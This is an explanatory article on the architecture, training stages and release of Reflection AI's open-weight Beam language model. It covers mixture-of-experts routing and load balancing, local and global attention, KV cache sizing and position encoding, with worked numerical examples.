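# Architecture and training of Reflection AI's Beam model

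## What Beam is and how its specification became public

Beam is a large language model, a program that reads text and continues it, made by the New York company Reflection AI. The company built it for coding, reasoning problems such as those in mathematics and science, and agent work, in which a model takes many steps on its own using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Reflection announced Beam on October 5, 2026, and made the model available for anyone to download on October 16. Forlini (2026), in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*, reported that the company is positioning it as a "workhorse" for businesses, the public sector and software developers. Workhorse models are fast, mid-sized models released for everyday work, as opposed to a company's largest and most capable ones.

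Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both former researchers at Google DeepMind, founded Reflection in March 2024. Laskin is chief executive, and Antonoglou is president and chief technology officer. The company first worked on autonomous coding. Its earlier agent, Asimov, ran on other companies' models, according to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, and Reflection had released no language model of its own before Beam. The company changed direction in 2025, when Reflection AI's *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* announced $2 billion in funding and a plan to build advanced open models. About $800 million of that came from the chipmaker Nvidia, Particle News reported. By April 2026 Laskin valued the company at $25 billion, and that summer it signed deals to rent computing power worth $6.3 billion from SpaceX and $1 billion from the cloud provider Nebius.

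### Tokens, parameters and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Beam has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Given the text so far, the model calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. Repeating this process hundreds or thousands of times produces essays, computer programs and commands to tools.

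Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, which are the numbers used in that calculation. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while people use the model.

The calculation has the form of a transformer, the design behind most current large language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 52 in Beam's case. Each layer contains two parts. The first is attention, which lets a token's vector take in information from the tokens before it. The second is a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. In a standard transformer both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. If *h* is the vector of one token as it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

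*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*, vectors of the earlier tokens)

*h″* = *h′* + FeedForward(*h′*)

The vector *h″* then enters the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

Suppose a program contains the line `count = len(items)`, and fifty lines later a programmer has typed `average = total /`. A sensible continuation is the name of a variable that holds the number of items. Attention is the part of the model that can carry this information from the earlier line. The feed-forward networks then process the combined information. Each of the 52 layers makes a small change to the vector for the slash, and after the last layer the accumulated changes should give `count` a high probability.

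Beam is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, which means that its feed-forward networks consist of many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. As a result, only 23.4 billion of Beam's 501.3 billion parameters (about one in 21) are active in processing any one token. The active count largely determines how much calculation each token requires, while the total determines how much memory the model needs.

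Beam's context window, the largest amount of text the model can take into account at once, is one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words of ordinary English. Reflection intends this mainly for agents, which accumulate long records of code, search results and earlier commands as they work.

### The order of training

Reflection trained Beam in stages, each starting from the parameters of the previous one. According to *Reflection AI debuts open-source Beam model with 501B parameters* (Deutscher, 2026), the company prepared for the first stage by training a small prototype and then a series of larger models, before training Beam Base, the model from which it made Beam.

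Reflection produced Beam Base by pretraining a model on 23.8 trillion tokens of text from the public web and commercial suppliers, including a good deal of program code. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token at each position in the text. The training software measures the error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the error is 0.69 when *p* is one half and 4.6 when *p* is one hundredth, so confident mistakes produce the largest errors. After each batch of text, the software adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

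A newly pretrained model can continue documents well but is unreliable at carrying out tasks, which mid-training begins to correct. Reflection used mid-training to extend Beam's context window to a million tokens and strengthen its reasoning. It split this training into two stages with different data. The first stage covered science and other specialist knowledge, competitive programming, software engineering and command-line use. Reflection stresses that it built the mid-training data around answers it could verify.

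In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks instead of imitating text. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A program or another model assigns the result a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely. The order of the stages matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows some of the time. If every attempt at a task fails, they all earn the same reward and the model has little to learn from. According to Deutscher, this stage also used the most hardware.

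Accounts from October mostly describe only these three stages, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a slightly more complicated sequence. Reflection uses "post-training" for everything after mid-training, including supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples of tasks, and reinforcement learning. It also trained separate specialist versions of the model and merged them by on-policy distillation, in which one model produces its own answers and learns from the specialists' assessment of them. Reflection calls these specialists "experts" too, but they are whole models, unlike the small subnetworks of the same name inside a mixture-of-experts layer.

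### From announcement to technical report

Axios reported on October 4 that a launch was close, and the next day Reflection published a blog post, *Introducing Beam*, with the main design figures, an outline of the training and a set of benchmark scores. The model was not yet available to download. Constantin (2026), in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*, reported that a select group of users could try an early version through a waitlist and that Reflection was still finishing its red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior. The scores all came from the company. Park (2026), in *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam*, a detailed review for the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR, pointed out that the post's own tables and figures were the only evidence available at that point. Reflection promised that later in October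 it would release the weights (parameters), a technical report, a model card and tools for running, testing and adapting the model.

The timetable was open to some doubt because the company had originally aimed to release a model in early 2026 and had missed that date. Before the weights came out, FutureSearch estimated a 10% chance that they would appear by October 15, 2026, and its median date was January 25, 2027.

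Reflection released Beam's weights on October 16 on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share and download AI models. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, noted that Meta had released a larger open model, Muse Spark Open, a day earlier. Reflection published the weights with a model card, a short document describing a model's properties and limits. It also released code for fine-tuning Beam (training it further for a particular purpose), tools for measuring how fine-tuning affects its abilities and safety, and a small companion model that speeds up text generation, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*. Reflection planned to release more training recipes within days.

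Reflection posted the technical report, which was due in October, in November on arXiv, the free online archive of research papers. It runs to more than 150 pages, with chapters on how the company filtered its data, chose its training settings and kept its hardware running. Nearly forty pages cover safety, including tests by the outside firms Gray Swan and Irregular.

### Specification

The table collects the basic figures. Where several sources have the same figure, it names the most direct one.

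| Property | Beam | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 501.3 billion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Active parameters per token | 23.4 billion | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Layers | 52 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Experts | 256 | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Vocabulary | about 152,000 tokens | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Input and output | text only | Park |
| Pretraining data | 23.8 trillion tokens | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
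| Context window | 1 million tokens | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| License for the weights | Apache 2.0 | Marshall |

Most news coverage gives Beam's parameter counts as 501 billion and 23 billion because the October 5 post used those rounded figures. The model card already listed more exact figures for the same model, 501.3 billion and 23.4 billion, when the weights came out, as EconoTimes' *Reflection AI Makes Beam Weights Available for Download to Developers* (2026) reported. The technical report repeats them. "About 500 billion" is the first figure rounded further.

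Some of these rows are easier to check than others. Anyone who downloads Beam can count its layers, experts and parameters. The files don't record the size of the pretraining data, so Reflection is the only source for that figure. Users can confirm that the model accepts a million tokens of context, but they would have to test how well it uses them.

Beam handles only text, so users have to convert photographs, charts and scanned pages to text with another program before the model can work with them.

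### Open weights and open source

The best-known AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly sell access to models that run on machines they control. With an open-weight model, customers can get all the parameters, fine-tune the model as they like, run it on their own hardware and keep their data there. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes the market for Beam as Western companies and governments that do not want to use Chinese models or are not allowed to. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, so these customers have had fewer to choose from.

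Capelouto and Gold call Beam "open-source", as does Deutscher. Constantin's term, "open-weight", is more precise. Source code is the text that programmers write and from which a computer builds the working program. Anyone who has it can see how the program works, change it and rebuild it. A model's weights are closer to the finished program. People can run them and alter them by fine-tuning, but producing them from scratch also requires the training data and the code that ran the training. A fully open-source release, in the strict sense, includes these as well.

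Particle News reported that, at the time of its $2 billion funding round, Reflection planned to publish weights, keep its datasets and full training pipelines proprietary, and earn money by selling AI systems to businesses and governments. According to Park, the company commits on its website to releasing model weights, technical reports, and the tools and environments for reinforcement learning, but not pretraining data. The October 16 release fits this plan, since its training recipes are for adapting the finished Beam, which is a much smaller task than making another one.

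Within those limits, the terms are permissive. Apache 2.0, a standard software license, lets people use, modify and redistribute the material, including commercially, as long as they keep the license and copyright notices. Meta attached more conditions to Muse Spark Open. Products built on it must display its name, and a company with more than $20 million in revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model as a service.

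Reflection argues that openness also makes AI safer, because more researchers can look for weaknesses in a system they can inspect. With Beam's weights, researchers can probe its internal workings, try to strip out its safeguards, or rerun a benchmark under their own conditions. But they cannot search the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text to check whether Beam scored well on a test because the questions were in that text. They have to rely on the technical report's description of how Reflection removed such material.

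## How the mixture-of-experts layers work

In 49 of Beam's 52 layers, the feed-forward network consists of 256 experts, and each token passes through eight of them. The other three layers are dense, meaning that every token passes through the same feed-forward network. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives these figures, along with the size of each expert and the rules for choosing among them.

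The experts in each layer start with random parameters and become different during training because the layer's router, a small learned component, sends them different tokens. Nobody assigns them subjects such as chemistry or Python, and the resulting division of work need not match any category a person would recognize.

### One token through a layer

A token arrives at the feed-forward part of a layer as a vector *x* of 5,120 numbers. The router holds a list of 5,120 learned numbers for each expert. It multiplies each list by *x*, position by position, and adds up the products. This gives every expert a raw score *z*, which can be positive or negative. A sigmoid function then turns each raw score into a value *s* between 0 and 1:

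*s*ᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ᵢ))

The router picks the *k* experts with the highest scores, and the layer runs only those. The output is a weighted sum:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ(*x*) *E*ᵢ(*x*), over the *k* chosen experts

Here *E*ᵢ(*x*) is the vector that expert *i* produces, and *g*ᵢ(*x*) is its weight. Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* gives the same formula for mixture-of-experts models in general, with a router that computes a probability distribution over all the experts. In that version, raising one expert's probability lowers the others. Beam uses a sigmoid to score each expert separately. The layer then divides each chosen expert's score *s* by the total for all the chosen experts, so that the weights add up to 1.

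Beam has *k* = 8, but four experts and *k* = 2 are enough for an example.

| Expert | Raw score *z* | Sigmoid *s* | Weight *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 0.20 | not chosen |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.50 | not chosen |

Experts 1 and 3 have the highest scores. Their sigmoid values add up to 1.50, so their weights are 0.90/1.50 = 0.6 and 0.60/1.50 = 0.4. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers, and that expert 1 produced (2, 1) and expert 3 produced (−1, 4). The layer's output would be:

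*y* = 0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (−1, 4) = (0.8, 2.2)

Experts 2 and 4 do no calculation for this token. The model then adds *y* to the token's vector as usual. The next token in the text may go to a different pair of experts. Each mixture-of-experts layer has its own router and its own experts, so in Beam a token passes through 392 experts (8 in each of 49 layers) out of 12,544.

Training adjusts the router through the weights on the experts' outputs. If the prediction would have been better with more of expert 1's output, training raises expert 1's score for similar tokens. But an expert outside the top *k* contributes nothing to the output, so the prediction error doesn't show whether that expert would have done better.

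### Many small experts

Each of Beam's experts is a SwiGLU network with three matrices. Two of the matrices each turn the 5,120 numbers of *x* into 2,560. The expert applies a smooth function to one of these results and multiplies it by the other, number by number. The third matrix turns the 2,560 products back into a vector of 5,120 numbers. Each expert therefore has 3 × 5,120 × 2,560, or about 39.3 million, parameters.

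Each expert has a width of 2,560. The feed-forward networks in the three dense layers are eight times as wide, at 20,480, so a token gets about the same amount of feed-forward computation in every layer.

Reflection could have divided the same parameters among fewer, larger experts. With 64 experts of width 10,240 and two chosen per token, a layer would have the same total size and its experts would do the same amount of computation, but the router would have only 2,016 possible pairs to choose from. Choosing eight from 256 allows about 410 trillion combinations. Designers call these smaller experts "fine-grained" and use them for this flexibility. A large expert has to serve a broad mix of tokens, while small ones can each do something narrower, so the router can choose a set that suits the token better. The benefit is smaller than the number of combinations suggests, since many would give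 nearly the same result and most will never occur. Small experts are also harder to run efficiently, because each token's vector has to be sent to eight experts instead of two, often on different chips, and the chips handle a few large matrices better than many small ones.

The idea comes from DeepSeekMoE, a design that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2024. It paired fine-grained experts with shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. Shared experts are meant to hold what nearly all tokens need, so that the routed experts don't each have to learn it. Beam largely follows the DeepSeek design but has no shared expert, and Reflection doesn't explain why. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 256 routed experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

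### Keeping the experts in balance

Without a correction, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. Early in training, some experts get slightly more tokens than others by chance. These experts learn more, so their output becomes more useful and the router raises their scores, which brings them even more tokens. The other experts stay close to their random starting point. Nearly all of Beam's parameters are in its experts, so collapse could waste most of the memory the model occupies.

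Uneven routing also slows down the hardware. A model of this size spreads its experts over many GPUs, the processors that do the calculation, and a layer finishes only when the GPU with the most work does. If one expert gets four times its share of the tokens, the other GPUs spend much of their time waiting.

The traditional remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for imbalance that the training software adds to the prediction error. A common form is:

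*L* = *α* Σ *f*ᵢ *P*ᵢ, over all the experts

In this formula, *f*ᵢ is the number of tokens expert *i* received, divided by an even share, and *P*ᵢ is its average portion of the router's scores. The coefficient *α* sets the penalty's strength. With four experts and even routing, every *f* is 1 and every *P* is 0.25, so the sum is 1. If the router sends every token to experts 1 and 2 and splits the whole score equally between them, each has an *f* of 2 and a *P* of 0.5, and the sum rises to 2.

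*α* is difficult to choose. If it is too small, the imbalance remains, but a large value reduces accuracy because the router sends some tokens to experts that are worse at processing them in order to balance the load. Some designs also limit how many tokens each expert can process. Tokens over the limit skip that expert, which keeps the hardware from being overloaded but leaves some tokens partly unprocessed.

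Beam relies mainly on bias adjustment, a method that Wang and colleagues at DeepSeek published in 2024. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's raw score when it picks the top *k*. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of each expert that received more than its share of tokens and raises the bias of those that received less. The weights on the chosen experts' outputs still come from the scores without the bias.

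In the four-expert example, suppose expert 3 has been getting too many tokens and its bias has fallen to −0.3, while expert 4 has been getting too few and its bias has risen to 0.2. Their selection scores are now 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2, so the token goes to experts 1 and 4. Their weights are 0.90/1.40 = 0.64 and 0.50/1.40 = 0.36. The bias has changed which experts run without inflating expert 4's share of the output. At Reflection's rate of 0.001 per step, a bias needs at least 300 steps to reach −0.3.

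Reflection also added two penalties. One is an auxiliary loss with a coefficient of 0.0005, applied within each sequence of training text. Reflection describes this value as relatively high, and chose it to keep the experts balanced even on data unlike the pretraining mixture. The other, a z-loss with a coefficient of 0.00001, discourages very large raw scores, because a sigmoid is almost flat at its extremes. At a raw score of 10, *s* is already 0.99995, and changing the score hardly changes *s*, so the router has almost stopped learning about that expert.

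Even with these measures, Reflection found that routing can become unstable in large models, particularly late in training. It suspected the fixed size of the bias adjustments. Once the load is nearly even, large corrections are no longer necessary, but the biases go on moving by the same amount after every step. Tokens for which two experts have similar scores can then switch back and forth between them. Reflection therefore made the adjustment smaller over time. It stays at 0.001 during the warm-up, the short opening period of training, and then falls along a cosine curve:

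*η*(*t*) = 0.0005 × [1 + cos(π(*t* − *t*₀)/(*T* − *t*₀))]

Here *t* is the current step, *t*₀ is the end of the warm-up and *T* is the last step. Halfway between *t*₀ and *T* the adjustment is 0.0005, and at *T* it is zero.

By the end of pretraining, the busiest expert in each layer handled 1.04 times an even share of tokens, averaged over the mixture-of-experts layers. An even share is one token in 32, or about 740 billion of the 23.8 trillion in pretraining. Such a small excess rules out collapse in the ordinary sense, though a few layers could be less balanced than the average. Reflection says that the shrinking adjustment significantly improved stability, but its published graph shows only Beam's own run, which used all the measures together, so it's hard to tell how much this one contributed.

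The US start-up Arcee AI handled a similar problem differently when it trained Trinity Large, which uses only four of 256 experts per token. VentureBeat reported that Arcee developed a method called soft-clamped momentum expert bias updates (SMEBU) to stop a few experts from becoming "winners" while the rest remained untrained. SMEBU also adjusts biases, but the size of each correction depends on how far an expert's load is from an even share, up to a limit (the soft clamp). Momentum means that each correction also draws on the previous ones, which smooths out the noise from individual batches. Arcee's corrections therefore become smaller as the load evens out, while Beam's shrink on a fixed schedule whatever the load. A fixed schedule is simpler, but it leaves little ability to correct an imbalance that appears near the end of training.

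### Routing after pretraining

In mid-training, Reflection stopped balancing the load across experts. It switched off the z-loss, the auxiliary loss and the bias adjustments, and trained the routers on the prediction error alone. The data for that stage had much more science and code, so an even load would have meant sending some of those tokens to experts less suited to them. Reflection observed that enforcing balance as before could hinder specialization and make the model worse overall. It monitored the load on each expert and how widely the routers spread their scores to catch a collapse, and found that routing stayed stable. Each expert had already learned from hundreds of billions of tokens by then, which makes the vicious circle of early training less of a danger.

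During mid-training, the software fitted documents into fixed-length sequences by filling the gaps with padding tokens, which have no content. These tokens could be routed to the same few experts and overload them, so Reflection changed its training software to keep padding from reaching any expert.

Reflection froze the routers and their biases during reinforcement learning, but the choice of experts could still change because training continued to alter the vectors that enter the routers. The choice could also differ between the system that generated Beam's attempts at tasks and the one that used them to update the parameters, because the two systems round numbers slightly differently. Usually this makes little difference, but if the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts have raw scores of 0.5001 and 0.5000, a tiny error can swap them. Part of the layer's output then comes from a different expert,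 and the training system would be adjusting a calculation that had not produced the text.

Reflection solved this with routing replay. The generating system recorded which experts it used for each token, and the training system used the same ones, recalculating only their weights. Reflection also ran the routers at 32-bit precision, instead of the 16-bit precision it used for most of the model, to keep rounding errors small.

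Overloaded experts did cause failures at this stage. Beam sometimes routed so many tokens of its generated text to a small group of experts that the GPUs ran out of memory, even though the text was within the permitted length. Some of these incidents involved repetitive output, where similar tokens plausibly go to the same experts. But one followed a change in the mix of tasks and involved no repetition. Reflection concluded that token counts alone were not enough to predict memory use, and that it also needed to monitor how concentrated the routing was.

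### Less calculation, the same storage

The dimensions in the technical report are detailed enough to work out where Beam's parameters are.

| Part of the model | Total parameters (billions) | Used per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, 49 layers | 493.25 | 15.41 |
| Attention, 52 layers | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| Input and output vocabulary | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Feed-forward networks, 3 dense layers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
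| Routers | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All | 501.3 | 23.4 |

The sums match both of Reflection's headline figures. Experts make up more than 98% of the model but only about two-thirds of the active parameters. Beam uses eight of its 256 experts per token, or 3.1%, but 4.7% of its parameters, because every token also passes through all the attention layers and the other shared parts. These two percentages are easy to confuse. VentureBeat gives Trinity Large's active share as 1.56%, which is four experts out of 256, but the model's 13 billion active parameters are about 3.3% of its 400 billion total.

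Reflection estimates that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, which comes to roughly 140 billion operations per token for Beam. A dense model with 501 billion parameters would need about 3 trillion, or 21 times as many. Running a trained model takes about a third as many operations per token, because there is no error to trace back through the layers, and the dense model would still need 21 times as many as Beam. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention, which added only about 2% in pretraining but grow with the length of the text.

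The mixture-of-experts design reduces the calculation per token but not the memory Beam needs. All 501 billion parameters have to be in memory because consecutive tokens can need different experts, and the router chooses them only when a token reaches the layer. In the 16-bit version, the parameters take up about a terabyte. A dense model with 23 billion parameters would need about as much calculation per token as Beam but less than a twentieth of the memory. Beam's additional parameters give it room to store more facts and patterns.

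This trade-off works better when many people use the model at once. With one user, the hardware reads eight experts per layer for each new token, while the other 248 sit unused in expensive memory. A busy server processes tokens from many conversations together. If 100 tokens were assigned experts independently and evenly, they would together need about 96% of the experts in each layer. The server would then read nearly the whole model at every step, but it would share that work among 100 tokens, and little of the memory would go unused. Sparse models therefore suit data centers better than personal computers, although quantization (storing the parameters less precisely) makes them easier to fit on a personal computer.

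### Beam's size next to other open models

Beam is a mid-sized model by the standards of late 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters for Muse Spark Open, 42 billion of them active. SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion parameters in the published files for GLM-5.2 but found no active-parameter count from Z.ai for that version. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives 40 billion active parameters for GLM-5.2. Z.ai's *GLM-5* page lists the same active count for an earlier model in the line, which has 744 billion parameters in total.

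The table adds three models that Reflection compared with Beam Base: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 3.3% | VentureBeat |
| Beam | 501 billion | 23 billion | 4.7% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | 55 billion | 10.0% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
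| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 5.3% | *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | Meta |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | 4.1% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | *Beam Model Technical Report* |

Beam uses an unremarkable share of its parameters for each token. Trinity Large, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all use a smaller share. Beam needs only a little over half as much calculation per token as GLM-5.2 or Muse Spark Open, mostly because it is a smaller model. Nemotron 3 Ultra is close to Beam in total size, so the two need similar amounts of memory at the same precision, but Nemotron uses more than twice as many parameters per token.

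Going by the dimensions SemiAnalysis lists for GLM-5.2, its routers also choose eight of 256 experts, and each expert has about 38 million parameters, slightly fewer than one of Beam's. GLM-5.2 is so much larger mainly because it is deeper, with 75 mixture-of-experts layers to Beam's 49. A token therefore goes through 600 routed experts in GLM-5.2, plus the shared expert in each layer, compared with 392 in Beam. These counts allow a comparison of the computation per token, but the total for a complete answer also depends on how many tokens a model writes.

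## Attention layers and the one-million-token context

Attention, the part of each layer that connects a token with earlier ones, accounts for only about 1% of Beam's parameters but most of the computation when the text is very long. Beam reduces this computation by limiting most of its attention layers to the last 512 tokens.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. Training shapes the queries so that they match the keys of tokens with useful information, and the values hold the information that the layer passes on. For each token, the layer compares the query *q* with the key *k*ⱼ of every token so far, including the token itself:

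*s*ⱼ = (*q* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

*a*ⱼ = e^(*s*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*s*ᵢ), summing over all the tokens so far

output = Σ *a*ⱼ *v*ⱼ

The dot product *q* · *k*ⱼ is the same multiplication and addition that a router uses to score an expert. Dividing by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in each vector, keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. The second line, known as a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values *v*ⱼ.

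In the earlier example, a programmer has typed `average = total /` and the model needs the name of a variable that holds the number of items. Suppose the query for the slash is (2, 0, 1, 1), so *d* is 4, and only three earlier tokens matter. The numbers here are invented.

| Earlier token | Key | *q* · *k* | Score *s* | Weight *a* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | (2, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 3 | 0.844 | (4, 1) |
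| `total` | (0, 3, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.114 | (1, 0) |
| `items` | (0, 1, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.042 | (0, 2) |

The output is about (3.49, 0.93), which is mostly the value for `count`. After some further processing, the model adds it to the vector for the slash.

A layer runs many of these calculations side by side, in units called heads, each with its own queries. Beam uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists two more features of Beam's attention. The model normalizes the size of queries and keys before comparing them, which helps keep training stable. It also has a learned gate that can shrink a head's output. The attention weights always add up to 1, so without a gate a head has to pass something on even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant.

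### Why long texts are expensive

Each attention head compares every token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, which takes about *n*²/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore requires about 500,000 comparisons per head, and a text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion, a million times as many.

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text gets longer. The software stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them for every new token. The cache's memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but in a global layer the hardware has to read the whole cache each time the model generates a token.

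Raschka puts Beam's cache at 208 KiB per token at 16-bit precision, or 4 KiB for each of the 52 layers (a KiB is 1,024 bytes). If every layer kept every token, the cache for a million tokens would need 213 gigabytes. According to Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, a text of that length could hold ten copies of the first Harry Potter book. Beam's parameters need about a terabyte, but all users of a server share them, while each conversation has its own cache. Five such caches would need about as much memory as the parameters.

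Grouped-query attention makes Beam's key-value cache much smaller by having several heads share each set of keys and values. Beam's parameter counts suggest that six heads share each set. If every head had its own, the cache for a single one-million-token conversation would be about 1.3 terabytes.

### Local and global layers

In a global attention layer, a token can take information from all the preceding text. In a local, or sliding-window, layer, it can take information only from the most recent *w* tokens, so the software can discard older keys and values. According to Raschka, Beam has 9 global layers and 43 local ones, with a *w* of 512. That is nearly five local layers for each global one, although Park described the two types as alternating.

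Much of what a model needs to predict the next token is nearby, such as the start of the sentence or the previous line of code. Local layers can handle this as well as global ones. But fifty lines of code often exceed 512 tokens, so in the earlier example a local layer might not reach the definition of `count`.

Information can also pass through the local layers in stages, with each layer moving it forward by up to 511 tokens. In principle, the 43 local layers could carry it about 22,000 tokens, although each stage mixes it with other information. Over longer distances, Beam depends entirely on its nine global layers.

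Over a million tokens, a local layer makes about 512 million comparisons per head, a thousandth of what a global layer makes. In total, Beam makes about 17% as many comparisons as it would with 52 global layers.

Even so, attention becomes the largest part of the work in long texts. The parameter counts suggest that a token's queries contain 6,144 numbers in each layer. Comparing them with one earlier token and adding in that token's value then takes about 4 × 6,144 operations. For a token at the end of a million-token text, the nine global layers would need:

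9 × 1,000,000 × 4 × 6,144 ≈ 221 billion operations

The rest of the model needs about 47 billion. The two amounts are equal at around 210,000 tokens. Beam's 23 billion active parameters therefore indicate how much compute it needs well in short conversations but poorly in very long ones.

### The size of the cache

With *G* global layers, *L* local layers, a text of *n* tokens and a window of *w*, the number of positions in the cache is:

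stored positions = *G* × *n* + *L* × min(*n*, *w*)

For Beam at a million tokens, this gives:

9 × 1,000,000 + 43 × 512 = 9,022,016

With 52 global layers, a one-million-token context would require caching 52 million positions across the layers, which would take up 213 gigabytes at 4 KiB per position. Beam's cache takes up 37 gigabytes, of which the local layers account for less than a tenth of a gigabyte.

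| Length of text (tokens) | Beam's cache | With 52 global layers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 10,000 | 0.5 GB | 2.1 GB |
| 256,000 | 9.5 GB | 54.5 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 37.0 GB | 213.0 GB |

Raschka's gallery labels Beam's cache "high" because its figure of 208 KiB per token counts all 52 layers. The figure is correct for the first 512 tokens. After that, each new token replaces an old one in the local layers and adds only 36 KiB to the cache, all of it in the nine global layers.

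The same adjustment makes other open models comparable. Xiaomi's *Full-Pipeline Inference Optimization for MiMo-V2.5 Series* (2026) reports that mixing local and global layers cuts the cache to roughly a seventh, which matches the 10 global layers out of 70 in MiMo-V2.5-Pro. The figures below come from Raschka's layer counts and cache sizes and exclude the local layers.

| Model | Layers whose cache grows with the text | Added per token | At 1 million tokens |
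|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61, heavily compressed | 9.6 KiB | 10 GB |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12 of 60 | 12 KiB | 12 GB |
| Beam | 9 of 52 | 36 KiB | 37 GB |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 10 of 70 | 50 KiB | 51 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 16 of 62 | 64 KiB | 66 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 78, compressed | 93 KiB | 95 GB |

Beam's key-value cache is mid-sized among the six models. DeepSeek gets a much smaller cache by compressing the stored keys and values, and Nvidia does so by replacing most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which keep a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. GLM-5.2 has the largest cache, but its sparse attention avoids comparing each new token's query with every stored key. A small extra component selects which earlier tokens to attend to.

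Beam's layout is fairly conservative by comparison. It closely resembles that of Trinity Large, which also interleaves local and global layers and uses gated attention, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling model has 55 local and 11 global layers, and the vLLM project, which makes software for running models, credits this mix with making Inkling's million-token context efficient. Xiaomi cautions that such savings aren't automatic, because the serving software has to manage two kinds of cache with different rules for what to keep.

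### How the model represents position

The attention formula does not depend on a token's position. If the earlier tokens swapped places but kept their keys and values, the output would be the same, so models need another way to represent order.

The usual method is rotary position encoding (RoPE). It treats the numbers in each query and key as pairs, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position *i* meets a key at position *j*, one pair contributes this amount to the dot product:

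|*q*| |*k*| cos(*φ* + (*i* − *j*)*θ*)

Here |*q*| and |*k*| are the lengths of the two pairs, and *φ* is the angle between them before rotation. Only the distance *i* − *j* matters, so the same pattern works anywhere in a text. Each pair has its own speed of rotation, *θ*. For pair number *m*, counting from zero, it is:

*θ* = *b*^(−2*m*/*d*)

Fast pairs distinguish neighboring tokens and slow ones distinguish long distances. With a common base of *b* = 10,000 and vectors of 128 numbers, the slowest pair turns through about 54 degrees over 8,192 tokens and makes more than 18 full turns over a million. If a model is trained only on 8,192-token texts, most of those angles never occur in training, and its scores for distant tokens can become meaningless.

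*Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) describes changing the base, *b*, as the dominant remedy. If *b* rises to 10 million, the slowest pair rotates only about 7 degrees over a million tokens, well within the familiar range. The other pairs slow down by different amounts, so the model usually needs further training to adjust.

Beam largely avoids this problem. Raschka lists RoPE only for Beam's local layers, where the distance between two tokens is never more than 511, however long the text is. The global layers have no position encoding, an approach known as NoPE.

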